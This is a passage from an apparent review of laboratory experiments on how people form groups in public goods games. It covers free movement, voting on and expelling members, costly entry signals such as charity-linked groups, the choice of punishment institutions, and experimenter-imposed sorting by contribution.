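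High-return players gave about 11 of their 25 tokens in both versions and kept this up for all 65 rounds, while low-return players gave about 3 and drifted toward zero. But in the uncrowded version, a high-return player lost 0.2 points for each token contributed, and a low-return player lost 0.85. Low-return players therefore had much less reason to raise their contributions than free-riders do in an ordinary public goods game, where everyone loses the same amount per token.

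The expensive locations were a test of whether separating the two types of player is enough to stabilise communities. In the crowded version, high-return players made about 75% of the moves into these locations, and the average contribution there was 11.7 tokens, against 5.8 in the cheap locations. Yet the expensive communities broke up just as quickly. Communities did stabilise when all residents had to pay the same tax, as Robbett had found in *Experiments on the Dynamics of Community Formation* (2011). The two types then settled in separate places, although they often got stuck with a tax that was too high or too low until they could vote on it.

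### Clusters on a grid

Players in these experiments could join any group, however far away. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 2015) studied people who could move only one cell at a time. They put 20 players on a grid of 64 cells whose opposite edges connected. In each round, players chose one action, cooperate or defect, to use in a prisoner's dilemma with each player in the eight surrounding cells. The payoffs were 8 for defecting against a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Players could then move to an empty cell next to their own, without knowing what their new neighbours would do.

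Cooperation started at about 40% and fell to about 20%, roughly the level in earlier experiments on grids where nobody could move. Sometimes a few neighbours happened to cooperate at the same time and formed a cluster. Defectors then gathered at its edge, and the cooperators there got tired of being exploited and either moved away or began to defect, so the cluster disappeared within a few rounds. Cooperators could move away from a defector but could not stop one from moving next to them, which was also the problem in Karlsruhe.

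### Ranking partners and voting on newcomers

If free-riders can follow contributors from group to group because anyone may join, contributors should do better once they can refuse people. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, let people rank one another as prospective partners and used the rankings to form new groups at intervals. The groups formed in exact order of contributions, with the highest contributors together in the first group. Contributions and earnings were higher than in fixed groups.

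People with poor rankings in this experiment ended up grouped with each other rather than playing alone. Free-riders therefore had a reason to imitate cooperators, because generous contributions got them better partners later. Page and colleagues compared the middle of the game with the last period, when contributing could no longer attract better partners, and concluded that most people were conditional cooperators and a minority simply maximised their money. For that minority, a high contribution in the middle of the game was a way to get better partners and earn more later.

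*Endogenous Group Formation* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2008) compared three rules for changing groups: moving freely, needing the consent of the group a person wanted to join, and needing the consent of the group they wanted to leave. In a second study, *Coming and going* (2009), groups eventually became crowded as they added members. When entry required consent, people in groups of a given size contributed more, groups came closer to the best size, and some people earned more on average than under the other rules.

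Requiring members' consent worked less well when a group could only gain from more members. Robbett reports that people still often voted to refuse newcomers or to let members go. Contributions rose under restricted entry, but cooperators earned less because their groups stayed too small. Many members seem to have preferred a small group they trusted to the risk of admitting a free-rider, even where a free-rider would cost them nothing.

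### Paying to expel a member

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let groups expel members. Sixteen people played together for 15 rounds. Each received 10 experimental dollars per round, and every dollar contributed paid 0.20 to each member. Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% in the first round to 31% in the third and 8% in the last.

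In the expulsion version, players saw a list of everyone's contributions after every round except the last, and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half the group voted against a person, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game. Each player who had voted for a successful expulsion paid $0.25. The list also showed votes that fell short, which warned players who had narrowly avoided expulsion.

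Most people in most sessions voted for an expulsion at least once, although nobody would pay to expel anyone if all players cared only about money and all knew this. In the four sessions where people had already played without expulsion, contributions started at 83%, before anyone had voted, and approached 98% by the twelfth round. The groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. In another four sessions, people played the expulsion version twice, and expelled an average of 2.25 people the first time and 1.25 the second. In the second game, every remaining member contributed everything from the tenth round to the thirteenth.

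The same people played with and without expulsion, so their individual contributions can be compared. All but one of the players who were never expelled gave more under the threat of expulsion than without it, and the exception gave everything both times. Contributions were still significantly higher with expulsion when Cinyabuguma and colleagues included the expelled players, so the removal of low contributors cannot account for the whole increase.

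A few people voted against high contributors. High contributors cast fewer votes against low contributors than other people did, although they had the most reason to complain. Because expulsion required votes from half the group, the few votes against high contributors did not get any of them expelled. Everyone expelled was either the lowest or the next-lowest contributor, and the next lowest was expelled only together with the lowest.

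Members of the second group got 5 dollars a round instead of 10 and had no votes. The return on contributions was still 0.20 per member, so when the second group had fewer than five people, a contributed dollar returned less than a dollar to the group as a whole. Expulsion also cost the remaining members money. An expelled person had given a little over 6 dollars on average in the round that ended in their expulsion, and if they had kept giving that much, each remaining member would have received another 1.20 dollars a round.

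### Exclusion from a small group

A group of 16 can lose a few members without much trouble, but in a group of six each departure removes a sixth of the possible contributions. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) tested exclusion in groups of six in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*. Their 96 students in Bonn played ten rounds with exclusion and ten without, and half played the exclusion rounds first. Everyone had 10 tokens a round, and each contributed token paid 0.6 to every member, whatever the size of the group. After each round, members could each vote against one person. In a group of five or six, three votes shut that person out for the rest of the ten rounds. The excluded player still received 10 tokens a round but made no more decisions and got nothing from the group.

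In the first round, 70% of members cast a vote, and the 16 groups excluded nine people. By the end, they had excluded 33 of the 96. The remaining members gave more than 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds. The average was still around 70% with excluded people counted as giving nothing, while contributions in the version without exclusion declined sharply, as usual. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues conclude that exclusion raised earnings even after allowing for the lost members, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the difference in group average earnings over all ten rounds was significant only at the 7% level.

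A member who gives nothing in this game doesn't reduce the others' earnings by staying, because each token contributed returns the same amount to each person in a group of five as in a group of six. The same was true in the game with 16 players. Excluding a complete free-rider therefore brings the group no direct gain, and the group loses anything that person might have given later. The group can still gain better behaviour from those who remain. In the Bonn data, the larger the share of the group that voted against a person who kept their place, the more that person's contribution rose in the next round.

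### A way back in

Free-riders excluded in Bonn had no chance to do better. *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (Charness and Yang, 2008) reports an experiment that let excluded people back in. The paper compares permanent expulsion to the Athenian custom of ostracism, which banished a citizen for ten years and then allowed a return.

Nine people started in three groups of three, with 25 tokens each per round. After every third round, they learned what each member of their own group had given on average and what the other groups had given. Anyone could then leave their group. Those who stayed voted on each other, and a majority could exclude a member. Finally, groups and single players decided whether to merge, knowing each other's average contributions. A merger needed at least 60% support on each side. After 15 rounds, players got new identification numbers and played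 15 more.

A contributed token was worth 1.32 in total to a group of two and 2.58 to a group of nine, so the players did best as one large group. Contributions averaged 91%, excluding unmatched players and the rounds after the last vote. In a second version, the total value stopped rising at 1.6, once a group had four members, and contributions averaged 84%. In fixed groups of three, six or nine people, contributions fell to between 20% and 30%.

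Exclusion was again accurate, as groups only removed people who had given less than the group's average. Leaving voluntarily could also help high contributors in stingy groups, who could use their visible record to get into a better one. Free movement had also let founders in Karlsruhe signal, but here the members of the better group could turn away the people who followed.

The size of the groups depended on the payoffs:

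| | Value of a token keeps rising with group size | Value stops rising at four members |
|---|---|---|
| Times a group of five or more existed, out of all possible cases | 46 of 56 | 17 of 48 |
| Groups of four or more that stayed intact until the next vote | 78% | 43% |
| Exclusions from groups of four or more | 7 | 20 |

When larger groups brought no extra benefit, members were quicker to remove people, and the nine players most often ended up in groups of two, three and four. That split is inefficient because, even if everyone gives everything, members earn about 33 points each in the group of two and about 36 in the group of three, compared with 40 in a group of four or more. In one group of four and one of five, all nine could have earned 40 points each.

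Mergers helped the groups grow. In earlier experiments, two small cooperative groups could combine only if one dissolved and its members applied separately. Charness and Yang note that average earnings in a 2006 paper by Ahn, Isaac and Salmon reached at most 42.5% of the best possible result, though they also call that paper's payoffs highly unusual.

Charness and Yang count 39 of their 117 participants as redeemed, meaning that they gave on average less than 15 of their 25 tokens at the start of the first game, and at least 21.3, usually more than 24, late in the second. Permanent expulsion would presumably have removed many of them. But some may never have been free-riders. A person who gives 14 tokens to two strangers might well be a cautious conditional cooperator who gives more once the group has proved reliable.

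### After the last vote

The final rounds are a better test of whether people have reformed. In Charness and Yang's experiment, contributions fell sharply in the last three rounds of the second game, when no votes remained. They had also fallen, though by less, at the end of the first game. Charness and Yang conclude that the earlier cooperation was not simply due to a taste for altruism. A third of the participants had learned to cooperate while others could exclude them, but the change did not last.

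The payoffs explain why the threat is strong and why it ends suddenly. The table shows a player's calculated earnings per round in each game. For Charness and Yang's game, the figures are based on a group of nine with rising returns and an excluded player who is alone.

| Game | Everyone gives everything | One free-rider, everyone else gives everything | After expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 32 | 40 | 5 |
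| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 36 | 40 | 10 |
| Charness and Yang | 64 | 82 | 25 |

In the game with 16 players, a free-rider gains 8 dollars once and then loses 27 in each remaining round, which strongly deters free-riding in the middle of the game. But if everyone expects contributions to collapse in the last round, a member will earn only 10 dollars in that round, and an expelled player who keeps everything will earn 5. Expulsion after the second-to-last round therefore costs only 5 dollars, less than the 8 gained by free-riding. In Bonn it costs nothing, since members and excluded players would both keep their 10 tokens.

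People did not follow this logic back to the first round, as purely selfish players would. In the sessions that allowed expulsion from the start, contributions in the large groups stayed at 90% or more through round 14 of 15, although votes to expel increased toward the end as some members began to defect. The Bonn groups excluded four people in each of the last two rounds, compared with nine in total over the six rounds before. Players excluded that late lost little or nothing, so these votes look motivated more by anger than by deterrence.

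The prospect of a vote can raise contributions. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a 15-round game with a single expulsion vote after round 5. One version added a vote after round 10 on punishing the remaining members, and contributions were higher in the rounds before that vote.

### Sharing the cost instead of guarding the benefit

Expulsion only works if a group can keep outsiders from enjoying what its members provide. Clean air, for example, benefits everyone, so choosing who belongs to the group only determines who helps provide it. Several experiments and models cover goods of this kind.

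In McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund's *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), players vote on how many members a coalition needs before it takes effect, then decide whether to join. In theory, players who care only about money choose the most efficient requirement, and the coalition forms. Players who dislike inequality can prevent this outcome by insisting on a larger coalition than efficiency requires, because it leaves fewer people outside to free-ride.

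Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, tested a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally. People played 12 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each had 25 points and had to contribute between 5 and 20. Every contributed point gave each of the four group members 0.4 points, whether or not they had joined the partnership.

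Splitting the cost of contributions changes the incentives. A player acting alone pays 1 point for each point contributed and gets 0.4 back. In a partnership of three, an extra point costs each partner a third of a point and still returns 0.4, so even a selfish partner contributes the maximum. In a partnership of two, it costs each partner half a point, which is more than the 0.4 returned. Players decided in a random order whether to join, and in theory the first one stays out and the other three form a partnership.

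By direct calculation, the three partners then earn 31 points each and the outsider earns 46. If nobody joins and everyone gives the minimum, each earns 28. If all four joined and gave 20, each would earn 37, but each could earn more by being the only one to stay out.

In the experiment, a partnership formed 76% of the time. It had two members in 32% of all cases, three in 28% and four in 16%. The predicted pattern of joining accounted for only 2.4% of choices. In 11% of choices people were willing to join whatever the others did, and in 10% they refused regardless. Partners contributed about 5 to 6 points more than people in groups without a partnership, even in partnerships of two, where selfish players would not contribute more. Outsiders gave about the same as people in groups without a partnership, so the partners' extra contributions did not lead them to give more.

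## Choosing a group by its rules

In the partnerships that Buso and colleagues tested, players decided whether to accept a cost-sharing rule but did not choose their partners. A choice between rules can also sort people. If joining a group costs a free-rider more than it costs a cooperator, free-riders should stay out, and members don't need to vote on newcomers or have a record of their past.

Laurence Iannaccone made this argument in 1992 about religious groups and communes that impose apparently pointless costs on their members. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) explain that such costs screen out people who would have free-ridden and make activities outside the group less rewarding, so members put more into the group. It is hard to separate the two effects using field data, or to rule out that some people like making sacrifices.

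### Groups that give to the Red Cross

Brekke, Hauge and colleagues (2009), in *Playing with the Good Guys*, tested a costly choice of group on 87 students at the University of Oslo, who played in groups of three. Each student had 60 kroner a round, about 11 dollars. The experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so a student got back 0.67 kroner for each krone contributed. After playing once in random groups, students chose between "blue" groups, where each member got an extra 50 kroner a round, and "red" groups, where that money went to the Red Cross instead. They kept the same partners for ten rounds, then played 20 more in which they chose again and got new partners every round.

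Joining a red group costs everyone 50 kroner, so the cost separates cooperators from free-riders only if cooperators value the donation more. Brekke and colleagues therefore assume that people who like giving to charity also tend to like giving to their own group.

About 40% of students chose red. They contributed about 15 kroner more than blue members in the ten-round game and 21 more in the 20-round game. Over the ten rounds, blue contributions fell by about 24 kroner. Red contributions stayed within about 3 kroner of their starting level through round nine, then dropped by 9 in the last round.

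Free-riders had no financial reason to follow the cooperators. A free-rider who joined a red group lost 50 kroner, and the other two members would each have had to give 37.50 kroner more than members of a blue group to make up for it. The actual difference in giving was smaller. But in Karlsruhe, a free-rider could recover the cost of moving in a single round.

It is less clear that red groups attracted a different kind of person. Students who later chose red had given somewhat more in the opening game, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 20-round game, 65% of students switched between red and blue at least once, and the same person gave about 12 kroner more when in a red group, which is more than half of the overall gap of 21 kroner. Brekke and colleagues attribute this difference to conditional cooperation. Some students may also have picked red in rounds when they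 already meant to be generous. Students who switched gave less in their blue rounds, so red groups had not turned them into steady cooperators.

The journal article that Brekke, Hauge and colleagues (2011) published under the same title added a placebo version in which red members gave up the 50 kroner but no charity benefited. Guido and colleagues report that few people, if any, chose red, and cooperation broke down. They conclude that the signal works because of its social meaning. The payoffs also left little room for the cost alone to work. By direct calculation, members of a red group who all gave everything would earn 120 kroner each, compared with 110 for members of a blue group who all gave nothing.

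Karen Hauge and co-authors (2018) studied who joins the charity groups, using tables of conditional contributions like those of Fischbacher and Gächter. More generous people tended to choose red and less generous people blue. Most people in both kinds of group were conditional cooperators, and the two groups raised their contributions equally steeply as others gave more. Those who preferred red gave more at each level of others' giving, which helps explain why red contributions held up.

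### Giving up private return

Joining a red group cost the same however much a member then contributed. Aimone and colleagues designed a cost that falls mainly on people who contribute little. In groups of four, each player had 10 tokens, and a contributed token paid 0.4 to every member. A kept token was worth 1 in the ordinary game. In the "sacrifice" version, people first chose what they wanted a kept token to be worth in their group, from 0.55 to 0.95. The experimenters grouped the four people with the highest choices, then the next four, and so on, and set the value of a kept token in each group to the average of its members' choices.

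If kept tokens are worth 0.55, a free-rider loses 4.5 points compared with the ordinary game, someone who contributes 7 tokens loses 1.35, and a full contributor loses nothing. The sacrifice also reduces the net loss from contributing a token from 0.6 points to 0.15. A selfish player would still contribute nothing and would choose a value of 0.95 for kept tokens.

However, the threat from free-riders grows as a group becomes more cooperative. A free-rider earns 9.5 points in a group of free-riders at 0.95. In a group at 0.55, the same player earns 5.5 points plus 0.4 for every token the other three members contribute, which is more than 9.5 once they contribute over 10 tokens between them. Free-riders and cooperators can therefore separate perfectly only if cooperators give less than about a third of their tokens. Aimone and colleagues expect a few free-riders, whom they call infiltrators,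 to join groups that give more than that, until the risk of meeting another free-rider deters the rest.

Vikander, in *Sorting and Sustaining Cooperation*, found a related effect in a model of teams that face lay-offs on a known date. Cooperation before the lay-offs often works best if conditional cooperators can identify and work with each other. Raising the share of conditional cooperators can reduce cooperation if it gives selfish workers less reason to separate themselves from the cooperators.

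Aimone and colleagues ran the experiment with 120 people at George Mason University. Each person played the ordinary game once and the sacrifice game twice, and half played the ordinary game first. Slightly more than half chose 0.95, which meant no real sacrifice. The others ended up in groups that contributed far more:

| | Groups with a sacrifice | Groups without |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first sacrifice game (ordinary game played beforehand) | 3.75 | 1.34 |
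| Average contribution, first sacrifice game (ordinary game not yet played) | 4.89 | 2.50 |
| Average contribution, second sacrifice game | 4.75 | 1.40 |
| Share of free-riders, first sacrifice game | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Share of conditional cooperators, first sacrifice game | 54.5% | 35.9% |

Aimone and colleagues classified people by their conditional contributions. Because the sacrifice makes contributing cheaper, it could have led some free-riders to contribute before they were classified. The people who played the ordinary game first provide a better test, because their type was clear before they could choose a sacrifice. None of the 12 free-riders among them chose one, compared with 56% of the 25 conditional cooperators.

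In a control version, the experimenters randomly assigned 40 other people to groups in which a kept token was worth 0.60, 0.75 or 0.95. Those in the 0.60 groups contributed about 4.1 tokens in the first sacrifice game and 4.4 in the second. People who had chosen groups with values between 0.55 and 0.65 contributed 7.0 and 7.3. The lower value of kept tokens cannot explain this difference, since it was similar for both sets of people. However, the chosen groups had only 12 people in the first game and 20 in the second.

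Total earnings were slightly higher with a sacrifice, although the trend in the first sacrifice game was only marginally significant. Someone who joined a sacrifice group and gave nothing gained by it about half the time, and the average gain at most levels of sacrifice was 1 point or less. But people played the sacrifice game only twice, so free-riders had little time to learn how much the most cooperative groups were giving. A free-rider who joined three people giving 7 tokens each at 0.60 would have earned 14.4 points, compared with 9.5 from staying among free-riders. It is not known whether screening would keep working over 30 rounds, like those in Karlsruhe.

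### How much mixing the signal survives

In both experiments, people who chose the same rule played together. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2009) tested what happens when people also meet those who chose a different rule. Players repeatedly picked one of two groups over 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gained a player less in group A than in group B, so choosing A reduced the payoff for players who meant to defect but not for those who meant to cooperate.

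Grimm and Mengel varied the "viscosity" of the matching, or how much more likely players were to meet members of their own group. Players knew the share in each group and their own chance of meeting members of each. When viscosity was high, between 35% and 60% of players chose A and cooperated most of the time, while those in B almost never cooperated. When it was low, choosing A lost value as a signal because cooperators in A often met defectors from B.

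A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose everyone in A cooperates, nobody in B does, and players meet a member of their own group a fraction *x* of the time and a random player otherwise. Bergstrom's index of assortment is then *x*. If the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, cooperators do better than defectors only when more than half of their meetings are reserved for their own group, however clearly the choice of group reveals their type. The threshold depends on the payoffs.

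### Choosing between groups with and without punishment

A rule that lets members punish each other can also serve as a signal, since it should put off anyone who plans to free-ride. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) studied this with 84 people in seven populations of 12. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact replication with 1,008 people in seven European labs.

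In each of 30 rounds, players first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Each player then received 20 tokens for a public goods game with their group. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally among the group's members. All players then received another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could spend on other members. Each token spent either added 1 token to a member's earnings or took away 3. Players saw what everybody in both groups had contributed, received and earned, but they could not track individuals from round to round.

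In a group of 12, a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns about 17 more than by contributing them all. If six members each spend one token on punishment, the player loses 18, which is more than the gain. Members who care only about money would not spend tokens on punishment.

At first, only 37% of people joined the group with sanctions. Its members contributed 13 of their 20 tokens, compared with 7 in the other group. According to Guido and colleagues, the choice separated types well, with free-riders making up about 5% of the group with sanctions and 44% of the group without them. More than half of those who first chose sanctions were high contributors, and three-quarters of these paid to punish.

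In the first few rounds, players in the group with sanctions earned less, averaging about 37 tokens compared with 43 in the other group, and many moved to the group without sanctions from the second round on. Contributions there then collapsed, as they do in ordinary public goods games. After round five, earnings averaged 47 tokens in the group with sanctions and 41 in the other, and players moved back. By the last round, 93% of players were in the group with sanctions and contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens.

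The table compares the original with the seven replications. The last two columns are approximate averages over everyone in both groups, calculated from the group figures.

| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contribution with sanctions, last round | Contribution without, last round | Everyone, first round | Everyone, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 18.1 |
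| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 16.9 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 15.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 19.1 |

The later growth in membership and the higher contributions replicated, but the initial reluctance to join did not, since a majority chose sanctions from the start in every lab. Lo Iacono and colleagues had set three criteria for success in advance: a large majority choosing sanctions in the last round, higher contributions there, and higher earnings there. Five labs met all three. Oxford failed on membership and earnings, and Warsaw failed on earnings.

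Punishment probably explains the weak earnings in Oxford and Warsaw. Without sanctions, members would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution, which comes to about 48.6 in Oxford and 50.8 in Warsaw. Actual earnings in the last round were 42.6 and 45.8, so sanctions used up 5 to 6 tokens a head. In the original study, sanctions cost almost nothing by that point because members rarely needed to punish. Valencia's members spent little on punishment in the last round, but they contributed only about half their tokens, and joining paid off only after round ten.

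### Did the free-riders change?

Groups with sanctions might contribute more only because cooperators chose them. The population averages in the table are a test of this, because the population of 12 was fixed and moving people between groups cannot by itself raise the average over everyone. In the original experiment, that average roughly doubled, from 9 tokens to 18. It also rose in every replication, though only slightly in Oxford. In Brekke and colleagues' ten-round game, by contrast, the average over red and blue groups together fell by 17 of 60 kroner. The two experiments differ in more than the rule, including in group size, but the comparison fits the idea that a charity signal separates people without making them more cooperative.

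A rough calculation using figures from the original suggests that the rise came at least partly from free-riders who began contributing more, not only from cautious cooperators who gave more once they felt safe. In the first round, 53 people chose the group without sanctions. If 44% of them free-rode, meaning they gave 5 tokens or fewer, that makes about 23 free-riders. Only six people were in that group in the last round, so at least 17 of the 23 must have been in the group with sanctions. The 78 members of that group together kept only about 55 tokens, and anyone still free-riding would have kept at least 15, so no more than three of them can have been free-riding. At least 14 of the original 23 had therefore stopped. Guido and colleagues likewise report that people who moved into the group with sanctions increased their contributions significantly, and that even former free-riders became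 full cooperators.

Lo Iacono and colleagues also found that each punishment token a member received was associated with a contribution roughly 0.3 to 0.6 tokens higher in the next round, depending on the lab, compared with 0.44 in the original experiment. These estimates include only people who stayed in the group, so they miss those who responded to punishment by leaving. Low contributors also receive most of the punishment and have the most room to increase their contributions, so some might have given more anyway. The population averages avoid both problems and are stronger evidence that behaviour changed.

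The original experiment cannot show whether the former free-riders' disposition changed lastingly, because the threat of punishment never ended. Members could still punish each other in the last round, after seeing the contributions, which explains why contributions could stay near the maximum to the end. In Charness and Yang's experiment, the last vote came three rounds before the end, and contributions then dropped sharply. In the original experiment, the people who chose the group without sanctions at the end gave only 1 to 3 tokens on average, which suggests that free-riding was still attractive where nobody could punish it.

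### Leaving a free-rider or punishing one

Free movement and punishment reinforced each other in these experiments. Free-riders could avoid sanctions by leaving, and in the early rounds they earned more by doing so. Once the cooperators had left the group without sanctions, however, the free-riders there had nobody to exploit, without anyone having to exclude them. They could then earn more by joining the group with sanctions and contributing. Under a costly entry rule like the one in Oslo, free-riders can join only by giving up the same money as everyone else.

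When Barclay and Raihani's players could both switch partners and punish, they did each about equally often. Switching may just send the free-rider to somebody else, while punishment gives them a reason to contribute without ending the partnership. Page and colleagues ran a version of their ranking experiment that allowed punishment. Guido and colleagues report that punishment significantly improved cooperation.

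The 2006 experiment also allowed rewards, but these did little to recruit free-riders, because members mostly rewarded people who were already contributing. Gürerk left rewards out of a 2013 follow-up, which tested whether people would accept punishment sooner if they knew how it had worked before. In one version, players learned nothing about earlier experiments. In another, they saw a round-by-round report from an earlier session, with group sizes, average contributions, punishment and earnings. In a third, they saw only which groups people had chosen.

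With the full report, more people joined the punishing group at the start, and eventually everyone did. Contributions rose steadily to near the maximum, and members spent less on punishment, which reduced the early losses. The shorter report had a significantly different effect, so players were not just copying earlier choices. Knowing that punishment had eventually been profitable seems to have helped them accept its early cost.

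### When contributions are hard to see

Punishment, like refusing a partner, depends on knowing who contributed. Andreas Nicklisch and co-authors (2016) let players choose among three groups: one without punishment, one in which members punished each other, and one in which a randomly chosen participant did all the punishing. Players could switch every four rounds. The information they saw about each other's contributions was always correct in one version, correct 90% of the time in another, and correct half the time in a third.

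With perfect information, most people chose the group in which members punished each other. When the information was 90% accurate, they were about equally attracted to all three groups, and when it was 50% accurate, most chose the group without punishment.

A fairly small error can do this much damage because of the label problem in Bergstrom's model. Suppose that 90% of a group contributes and one report in ten is wrong, showing a contributor as a free-rider or the reverse. Then 9% of members are contributors reported as free-riders, and another 9% are free-riders reported correctly. Half of all punishment aimed at apparent free-riders would fall on contributors.

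Giving one person the power to punish can also stop players from punishing people who contribute. In an experiment on self-chosen institutions by the economist Ernst Fehr and a co-author, a shared norm appeared to guide both contributions and punishment, and punishment of contributors almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions. But judges, too, need to know who contributed. When half the information was wrong, most players in Nicklisch's experiment did not want anyone to have the power to punish.

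## Groups sorted by choice compared with groups sorted by the experimenter

People who choose a group that gives to the Red Cross, or one whose members can punish, end up with a different mix of partners, but the act of choosing might also affect how much they cooperate. Guido and colleagues cite several experiments in which people cooperated more under a rule they had chosen than under the same rule imposed on them. If only the mix matters, an experimenter who knows everyone's type should get just as much cooperation by assigning people to the same groups.

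### Sorting people without asking them

Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, grouped first-semester students at the University of St. Gallen by how much they contributed. The students first played a public goods game once, in random groups of three. Each had 20 tokens, and each contributed token paid 0.6 to every member. The students did not learn the result or know that their contribution would matter later. The experimenters then put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They announced this rule, told everyone what their new partners had contributed, and had the groups play ten rounds. Other students played the ten rounds in random groups.

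Contributions averaged 13.9 tokens in the sorted groups and 9.5 in the random ones. The table splits both sets into thirds, ranking the sorted groups by the opening game and the random groups by their later contributions. The bottom third's ten-round averages are approximations calculated from the other figures.

| | Sorted groups, opening game | Sorted groups, ten rounds | Random groups, ten rounds |
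|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom third | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |

The sorted high contributors gave 4.3 tokens more than the best third of random groups, a demanding benchmark because it shows how well groups can do by luck alone. The middle sorted groups at first contributed about as much as the middle random groups, but their contributions then rose. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many people are willing to cooperate but hesitate until they see that their group contains no strong free-riders.

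Gächter and Thöni had expected groups of the lowest contributors to give less than the worst random groups. Instead, these students gave about ten times as much per round as in the opening game. Gächter and Thöni offer two explanations and call both speculative. The low contributors may have realised that the group had nobody to exploit, so they could earn more only by cooperating. Or they may have believed that some of the others were pessimistic conditional cooperators, who would keep giving if encouraged. After nine rounds of cooperation, these groups stopped cooperating in the last round, when neither reason applied, while the median contribution in the top groups was still 20.

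The gain also depends on what the experimenter sorts by. Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann (1999) sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds of a repeated game and found no effect. Selfish players have reasons to contribute in a repeated game, so their contributions reveal less about them than a single anonymous decision does. Roberto Burlando and Francesco Guala (2005) combined four measures and waited a week before grouping similar people. Their conditional cooperators then gave almost everything until round 19 of 20. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Exogenous Matching Methods on Contribution*, Celse and Dargnies (2022) paired people with similar team spirit, and contributions were only 33% higher than with a random partner.

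### Being sorted and knowing it

The St. Gallen students knew how the experimenters had formed their groups, so the result combines the effect of having cooperative partners with the effect of expecting them. Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Daniel Houser and Kevin McCabe (2007) did not tell participants about the sorting. In each of ten rounds, 12 people contributed, and the experimenters then put the four highest contributors in one group, the next four in another and the four lowest in a third. According to Guido and colleagues, contributions were higher than under random grouping at each of three rates of return, and they fell more slowly. By the fourth round at the latest, people who started out cooperative gave more than their counterparts in the random version. They met fewer free-riders, though they did not know why, and so had less reason to cut back.

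Angela de Oliveira, Rachel Croson and Catherine Eckel (2015) tested whether knowing the types of people in a group affects how much its members give. They used an online game to classify people as selfish or as conditional cooperators, then brought them to the laboratory on another day for 15 rounds in groups of three. Only some groups learned which types they contained. Knowing made a difference only in groups of three conditional cooperators, who gave more when they knew. Later studies disagree about the effect of this kind of information. People who join a costly group, such as the red groups in Oslo, also learn something about the other members, because they have all made the same choice.

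When players did not know their group's make-up, groups of three conditional cooperators gave about as much as groups of two conditional cooperators and one selfish player. Guido and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest that some of the cooperators may have been unconditional, and so did not respond to free-riding, or that the selfish player may have contributed for strategic reasons because the group was so small.

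If people know that their current contribution decides their group, free-riders have a reason to contribute. Gunnthorsdottir and three co-authors (2010) explained the sorting rule to players. In theory, all but two or three of the 12 should then give everything, and an example shows why. Suppose that each player has 20 tokens, a contributed token pays 0.5 to each of the four group members, and chance breaks ties. Ten players give everything and two give nothing:

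- Eight of the ten contributors end up in groups where everyone gives everything, and earn 40 each. The other two share the last group with the free-riders and earn 20. A contributor therefore averages 36.
- A contributor who switched to giving nothing would certainly be in the last group and would earn 30.
- The two free-riders earn 40 each. If one of them switched to giving everything, he or she would average about 37.

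Nobody gains by switching, and Guido and colleagues report that contributions in the experiment settled near the predicted level and stayed there for all 80 rounds. The rule gives free-riders the same incentive as the rankings in Page and colleagues' experiment.

Heinrich Nax and co-authors (2017) added errors to the measurements of contributions used to sort people into groups. With few or no errors, contributions came close to the best possible level. With many errors, sorting was too inaccurate to give purely selfish players any reason to contribute, so they should all give nothing, but contributions settled at an intermediate level.

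### The pooled comparison

Guido and colleagues surveyed 62 papers and pooled the raw data from 12 of them, covering 303 groups and 1,164 people. They included only laboratory experiments with real payments in which groups of more than two people with equal endowments played a repeated public goods game. Fourteen papers qualified, but two had no usable data. In seven of the papers, with 700 people, the groups count as self-sorted. These papers include the experiments with charity groups in Oslo, Page and colleagues' rankings and a choice of punishment. In the other five, with 464 people, the experimenters assigned people to groups. Those five include the studies by Gächter and Thöni, de Oliveira and co-authors, and Gunnthorsdottir and co-authors (2007).

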